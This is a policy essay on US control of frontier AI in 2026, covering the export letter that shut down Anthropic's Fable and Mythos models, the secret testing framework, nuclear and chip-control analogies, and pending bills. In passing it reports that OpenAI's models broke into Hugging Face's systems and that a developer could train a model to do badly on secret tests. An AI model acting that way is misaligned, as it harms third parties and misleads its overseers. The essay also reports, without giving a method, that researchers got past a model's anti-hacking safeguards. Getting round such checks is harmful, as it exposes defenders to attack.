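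On 2 June, Trump signed the final version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409; White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in the tests. The Brennan Center could not tell what would happen if officials and a developer still disagreed on the thirtieth day.

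Some officials had compared the plan to the approval that drug makers need from the Food and Drug Administration. The final order rejects that approach. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause does not remove powers that officials have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

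### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block hacking. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and that nobody had objected.

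On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. An Anthropic source said officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic left them running. At 5.21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign country or any "foreign person", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. In export law a foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not an American citizen or permanent resident, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's engineers in the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

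He cited two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service, but it applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for fearing such a transfer, but finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner.

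The other provision, in the 2018 export law, allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. It lists letters to individual companies as one form these controls can take, which helps the department. But it refers to technologies that the government has already identified through a process with public comment. Although BIS had named AI as a candidate category in 2018, it had not taken comments on Fable, which was three days old.

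A bar on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Many users did not log in to Claude directly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that companies had built the models into their own tools, which might automatically pass on requests from foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody that night.

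When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, phoned Lutnick to say that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Export law covers foreign access and largely doesn't cover Americans using an American product at home. If the official's account is right, the department used a nationality rule to obtain a domestic recall for which it had cited no authority.

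### Two accounts of the flaw

Administration officials say they asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Sacks said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that a senior official told Politico export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials say Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the underlying model's full hacking ability. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a second worry, that someone connected with China had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear who or how.

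Anthropic said officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the bypass had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other companies' models could also find. American and British officials had helped test the safeguards before release. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including competitors', and said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its findings.

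Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much ability the bypass gave access to. Fable's underlying model was better at hacking than its competitors, so a serious bypass would have been more dangerous in Fable than in a weaker model. An administration official gave roughly this reason for not acting against other models. But if weaker models could do everything the researchers got Fable to do, the bypass had not given access to the abilities that set Fable apart. The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point, although Anthropic produced or supplied most of it, and officials have described their own tests only in general terms.

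### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, told the company that its first repairs were not good enough. Fable stayed off, but on 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos to its own foreign staff and to a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

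Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a safeguard that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the safeguard also refused more harmless requests. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter for Reuters, the company also committed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick had therefore used controls on two models to obtain commitments that also covered later ones. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

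Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, because "is informed" letters don't require it. The Commerce Department would normally arrange such a review even for a single sale of chips to Shanghai, but it withdrew this product from customers worldwide without one.

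### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, makes drafting tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. When one of them sent Fable a question, the model stayed on its servers and only the answer went to Canada. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might treat as the export:

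| Possible export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff with access to them | Customers never receive the weights |
| A particular answer | Foreigners who receive controlled know-how | Most answers contain none |
| Use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export |

The model's weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. An export control on them would not have affected Legion's developers, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom were probably needed to repair the safeguards.

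A model's answers are a more promising basis for control. Export law covers information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable gave a foreign engineer unpublished know-how for making jet-engine turbine blades, the company might need a licence, just as it would if an employee did so. An answer that only tidied a contract clause would not be controlled. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help with. An answer that nobody has requested yet is also only a potential release, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

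The department therefore probably needed to show that using a model is an export. Its best argument is that a foreign laboratory could acquire much of a model's ability without stealing the weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the replies. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing it. But BIS leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also takes so many questions that it is a better reason to limit heavy or suspicious users than to cut off a law firm's software supplier.

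BIS's own record is also a problem for the department. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if the users received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. That January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it, though legislators sometimes pass bills merely to remove doubt. Even in its November 2026 rule on Chinese companies that rent computing power, BIS required a licence for shipping the chips, not for renting the computing power.

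Rozenshtein calls the department's authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. The argument for that authority is weakest on remote use, which a ban on all foreign customers depended on most.

Anthropic complied and negotiated, so one of its customers, Legion, sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reports that the complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion can answer that he reserved the right to bring them back, but it also has to overcome the export law's exemption from ordinary court review. If a court dismisses the case without ruling on whether the department exceeded its powers,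 other AI companies still won't know the limits of those powers when the next letter comes.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government restricted OpenAI's next model without sending a letter. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested the restriction, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. OpenAI had seen what happened to Fable, but it had not been told what Anthropic and the White House were discussing.

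Officials met the 1 August deadline for the framework required by the June order. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House decided not to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

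Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. Hiding which models the framework covers is harder to justify, given that BIS publishes its thresholds for chips. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure of computing or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

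Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) disclosed that the framework does not restrict open-weight models once developers have released them. It therefore doesn't cover the Chinese models that anyone can download, whose developers have little reason to cooperate with Washington. If such a model matched Mythos, the framework would delay the American product while the Chinese one remained available.

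### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argues that firms now need the government's approval in practice for the leading American models, although no law requires it. Conner, who also wrote the October essay, accepts that a president may need the power to stop a dangerous model, but objects that Congress has not granted it and that nobody outside the administration can see how officials use it. He points out that officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other.

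The administration responds that the framework is voluntary and that the order disclaims licensing. It can also point out that it withdrew the controls on Anthropic within three weeks and that OpenAI waited 12 days for a broad launch. No official has claimed a general power to approve models.

Officials have come close to claiming one, though. On the weekend of the shutdown, an administration official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A request is voluntary only if a developer can safely refuse it, and Anthropic received the letter within hours of refusing one on the afternoon of 12 June.

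"De facto licensing" therefore seems an accurate description for American companies that keep their weights secret and have models about as capable as Mythos. In one respect, their position is worse than under formal licensing, which would give them an application process and a standard to meet. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based" in a Politico interview quoted by PYMNTS. There is no good evidence that smaller developers or ordinary AI products face the same pressure.

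### China, Britain and the rest of Europe

China also restricts technology exports through a published list. In August 2020 it added the kind of algorithm that recommends videos to users, while the American government was trying to make ByteDance, a Chinese company, sell TikTok. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm with the app. Since 2023, China has also required companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment, mainly to control political content. Yet it has let Chinese developers publish the weights of advanced models for anyone in the world to copy, which limits what export controls on algorithms can achieve.

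Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its aims moved towards security more than its powers did, because it tests models by agreement with developers and cannot block a release. It helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this did not protect British users when Washington ordered the shutdown.

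Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country dependent on others for its technology is one "that can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the administration's actions with a national security memorandum it issued a week before the letter. In the memorandum, the administration insisted that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American personnel depend. It then made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Amodei's two best models were still switched off when he joined G7 leaders for lunch in France on 17 June.

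The European Union has kept closer to economic regulation. Its AI Act sets out public duties for developers of general-purpose models, backed by fines that companies can challenge in court, and exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. A European official who finds a model unsafe has to act under that law. But the act cannot make an American company keep a model available after the US government has told it to stop.

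### Where AI stands on the six points

Chips and models stood in different places by late 2026:

| | Advanced AI chips | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Limit rivals' military and computing power | Limit hacking by rivals and criminals |
| Who decides | Commerce Department, with other departments | Commerce for the June letter; Treasury, NSA and CISA for the tests |
| Default | Licence needed above a threshold for many destinations | Free to release in law; officials' agreement needed in practice |
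| Published evidence | Rules and thresholds | Almost none |
| Review | Mostly inside the department | No published procedure |
| Nationality | Central | Central in June, unclear since |

Chips are clearly under security control. Models have moved furthest toward it in how little evidence is published. Less is public than under ordinary export control, where exporters can at least read the rules they must obey. Models have also moved a long way in who decides. The decision-makers include the Treasury and the NSA, which are not product-safety regulators, and the president himself directed Lutnick to act against Anthropic.

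Judicial review is less settled. Judges were willing to examine the Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but they did so under procurement laws that allow companies to sue. Nobody has yet shown that a court will review an export letter about a model.

Advanced AI models have moved least toward security control in restrictions based on nationality. From 1 July, foreigners could again use Fable on the same terms as Americans, but they cannot obtain H200 chips or turbine blade drawings on the same terms. The government can still control who sees a model before release, and Conner could not tell whether the framework stops developers from sharing one with foreign governments.

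By default, a developer can legally release a model without a licence, and one whose model scores below a secret threshold can presumably ignore the arrangement. In practice, because the threshold is secret, the developer has to ask the government whether its model falls below it.

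## Which of these precedents fits advanced AI?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated Fable and Mythos as dual-use exports. Some people would rather see such models treated the way governments have treated reactors or airliners. The table compares the technologies on seven properties that affect how easily a government can control them.

| Property | Nuclear energy | Civil aviation | Dual-use goods | Advanced AI in 2026 |
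|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | No | Sometimes | Yes for training, less so for running a model |
| Ease of copying | Low | Low | Low for machines, high for software | Very high for anyone with the weights |
| Origin | State | Private, with military orders | Mostly private | Private |
| Civil market | None in 1946, later substantial | Tiny at first, later large | Large | Large |
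| Capable rivals | One state in 1945, nine in 2026 | Few for engines, more for aircraft | Varies | A handful of companies, mostly American or Chinese |
| Foreign staff | Vital during the war, few afterwards | Few | Many in universities and chip firms | Many |
| Ease of inspection | High at declared sites | High | High for machines, low for know-how | Moderate for chips, low for models |

Several entries are open to argument. Listing "state" as the origin of nuclear energy is debatable because university physicists discovered fission. But by 1946 the government owned every American plant that could make bomb material, and Congress only had to decide to keep them. AI companies have taken government contracts, but investors and customers paid for most of the work, so a government that wanted to own the models would have to buy or seize them.

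The wartime bomb project also depended on foreigners, including Fermi and Szilard, which suggests that a state can give foreign staff security clearance when it needs them. But many of those physicists were refugees with few other places to go. The June letter would have shut out some of Anthropic's own engineers, and an AI researcher who loses access to a model in San Francisco can probably find a job in London or Beijing.

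I rated models low for inspection because nobody can count the copies. A stolen model leaves no gap in an inventory, as a missing fuel assembly would, because the thief takes only a copy. If the developer cooperates, testers can find out what a model does, but not who else has it. Chips are easier to inspect because satellites can see a large data centre's building and power supply, though inspectors might still not know what the chips were computing.

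An advanced chip is much like a precision machine tool in these properties. A company's secret model weights are closer to the drawings for a turbine, and published weights are closer to the encryption software of the 1990s. "Advanced AI" is probably too broad a category to have a single precedent.

### What researchers take from the nuclear case

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Many of their lessons are warnings. Toby Ord infers from the success of Soviet spies that the main ideas of even a heavily guarded AI project would leak, and that rivals would stay close behind. A developer therefore can't plan to leave safety research until just before it builds something dangerous, because it would have very little time for it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

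Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it may encourage a developer to release a less mature system sooner. They were particularly worried about closely matched competitors. Work on domestic regulation is more encouraging. Wasil and colleagues borrow from reactor regulation the idea of "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that certain risks are below a set level. Trout models liability for catastrophic AI accidents on the rules for nuclear accidents.

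Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives people a vocabulary for rivalry between states, examples of what has failed, and an easier way to discuss radical proposals. Her method limits even this modest claim. She included only works that drew recommendations from the nuclear case, so we cannot tell from these 43 works whether their writers would have learned more from aviation or encryption.

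Critics in her review, including Sepasspour as well as Klyman and Piliero, object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI is general-purpose. Nuclear officials can often distinguish harmless uses from dangerous ones by the material involved. After 1946, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission could supply hospitals with radioactive isotopes that nobody could make into a nuclear bomb. But a hospital and a criminal can use the same AI model, so a rule strict enough to stop the criminal may also stop the hospital.

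### Can chips play uranium's part?

The usual reply is to control the chips instead of the software. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues argue governments can use advanced chips to control AI in a way they cannot use data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. Baker thinks inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones, if they concentrated on chips and developed their methods in advance.

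Sastry and colleagues also point out two limits to the nuclear comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and there is no nuclear equivalent of publishing a trained model's weights. The second limit looks much more serious. A country needs new uranium for every bomb, but it can copy a published model without training anything and needs chips only to run the copies.

Figures from 2026 allow a rough comparison with nuclear weapons, where the Soviet Union took four years to follow the first American bomb test. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For hacking, which prompted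 the June letter, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

These figures can't show how long the lag would have been without chip controls, and they leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released. But they do suggest that a shortage of chips works differently from a shortage of uranium. Suppose a rival has 1/r of the leader's computing power and learns the same training methods, and suppose those methods become sixfold more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. The rival can match the leader's present model once greater efficiency has made up for the missing chips:

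delay in years = log r ÷ log 6

A country without fissile material can never build a bomb, but a rival with less computing power than the leader in AI would only be delayed. A rival with a third of the leader's computing power would be about 7 months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 15 months behind. To keep a rival two years behind, the leader would need 36 times as much computing power. The delay would be longer if the leader could keep its methods secret, and shorter if the rival trained its model on answers from the leader's model.

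Chip controls can therefore delay a rival by some months and limit how many copies of a model it can run at once. Six months may be enough for hospitals and banks to repair the flaws that a new model finds in their software, though very little time to negotiate a treaty. A government can also waste the lead. If Chinese developers keep to their own schedule, a 30-day review before an American release uses up a third of a three-month lead.

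### Four arrangements

A government could run the leading AI projects itself, as the United States ran the bomb programme. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a project on that model in November 2024. A less far-reaching 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to join a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system. They would have to hand over weights and training data on request or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes with approval that the bill leaves open even nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

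State ownership makes sense only if officials would guard the model weights better than companies do, could keep the researchers, and had a lead long enough to last through the handover. A three-month lead might run out before the legal work was finished. The government would also be building AI, promoting it and judging its safety, a combination of roles that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission's credibility. Officials can direct companies without owning them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

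Other researchers prefer a civilian regulator like the FAA, with the armed forces under separate rules. Several works in Hatz's review recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate. Stein and colleagues would let private auditors check a company's governance and security but have public officials test the models where safety is critical. A civilian regulator could work if it had standards that predicted danger and if civilian models differed enough from military ones.

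Neither condition holds yet. The FAA can specify the load a wing must bear, but nobody has a comparable figure for a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have evaluators judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. That test would allow a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one, whereas a wing must bear the required load however useful the aircraft is. The second condition fails because Fable and Mythos were the same model with different safeguards, which made them more like the CFM56's engine core than the rest of the airliner. Hickey, another of the researchers Hatz reviews, thinks developers should make civilian and military systems easier to tell apart, which would also help a regulator.

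Export licensing needs less new law. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, would have participating states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and jointly keep chips from states that stayed out. Hendrycks and colleagues would also secure model weights to keep dangerous AI from rogue groups. Such controls assume that the controlled item has few suppliers, that they cooperate, and that buyers can't get something as good elsewhere. Chips come closest to meeting these conditions. Controls on weights work until someone steals or publishes them, and controls on access to a model work only while no open-weight model can do the same job.

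Export controls only cover who receives a technology, so even perfect ones would leave a large gap. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI had not exported anything.

An international agency like the IAEA could address accidents as well as rivalry. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed one in 2023. Inspectors would need something to count, most likely chips, and the main powers would have to agree that the danger justified letting inspectors in. That agreement seems harder to secure. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a treaty is likely until the main powers share an understanding of what stability in AI means and what they would gain by restraint.

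The nuclear model also took a long time to build, which counts against using it for AI. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that. Most of the researchers in Hatz's review who discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and several would combine functions from different bodies instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", under which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, accept norms for its use and share the benefits. This might need less intrusive inspection, but the countries left out would have the same complaint many have about the original treaty.

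### What the bills of 2026 would do

By early December 2026, Congress had several serious bills on frontier AI before it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, and *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains the bill's emergency powers. Anthropic drafted its own bill, based on a framework it had promoted since June. Politico published the confidential draft in October, and *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the draft's main terms. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November and followed it with a discussion draft.

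| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's leaked draft | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale | "Serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders; unacceptable danger for blocking a release |
| Evidence | Written finding by the commerce secretary | A detailed case that the Commerce Department puts to a court | Tests by government evaluators inside the companies |
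| Time limits | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk; no block until a court agrees | Emergency powers almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| Appeal | Hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, then federal courts | A judge decides from the start | Sponsors promise due process |

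The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit would have made no difference to the June shutdown, because Lutnick withdrew his controls after 18 days. The Act's trigger would have mattered more, because officials would have needed at least a preliminary determination that Fable threatened mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The public evidence about the bypass hardly supports such a determination, though secret evidence might. Officials would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close for that.

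Under the bill, Lutnick could still have tried to use export law. Rep. Trahan's office describes the bill's procedure as the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited a different reason, the fear that a foreign military intelligence service would get the model. Unless Congress closes the export law route, officials could avoid the hearing by citing a reason other than catastrophic risk.

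The FRONTIER Act's threshold could also exclude dangerous models. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company had used fewer for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Officials reviewing the threshold must consider efficiency gains, which are a reason to lower it, but they may only raise it. If a dangerous model fell below the threshold, officials could not use the emergency power on it, and its developer could not rely on the bill's protections.

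Anthropic's draft gives developers the most protection. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. This omission is serious, but Congress could fix it by adding one sentence.

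Speed is harder to fix. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but Anthropic's expedited case in the D.C. Circuit took more than six months. A company that had just lost two products on 90 minutes' notice has good reason to want a judge to review an order before it takes effect, but people threatened by a model that is already helping attackers would probably prefer the hearing to come afterwards, as in the FRONTIER Act.

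The two drafts also differ on who supplies the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license evaluators, check their independence from the industry, and revoke the licences of those whose methods became obsolete. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic said it would revise the part of the bill that limits state law, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

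The SAFE AI Act would rely much less on companies or hired evaluators. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs says that "No industry gets to police itself". Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power reactors. Hashim and colleagues add that the government could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, which no earlier bill had allowed. They support the bill but worry about the 18-month wait for most of its measures. That wait is six times as long as Raschka's estimate of the open-weight lag.

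Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This would turn the de facto licensing of 2026 into a formal system, though independent organisations, rather than government testers, would verify the models. July's AI Kill Switch Act is closer to security control in who would make decisions. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

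The proposals changed most on state law. Three would have overridden state rules on catastrophic risk: the July FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft, and the Senate draft described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed. By December the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act all left stronger state laws in place. Of these, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor, and the revised FRONTIER Act still had no binding federal safety standards.

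None of these bills could recall a dangerous open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Requiring approval before release would let regulators block a dangerous American model, but a developer in Beijing could publish its own model's weights without applying for approval.
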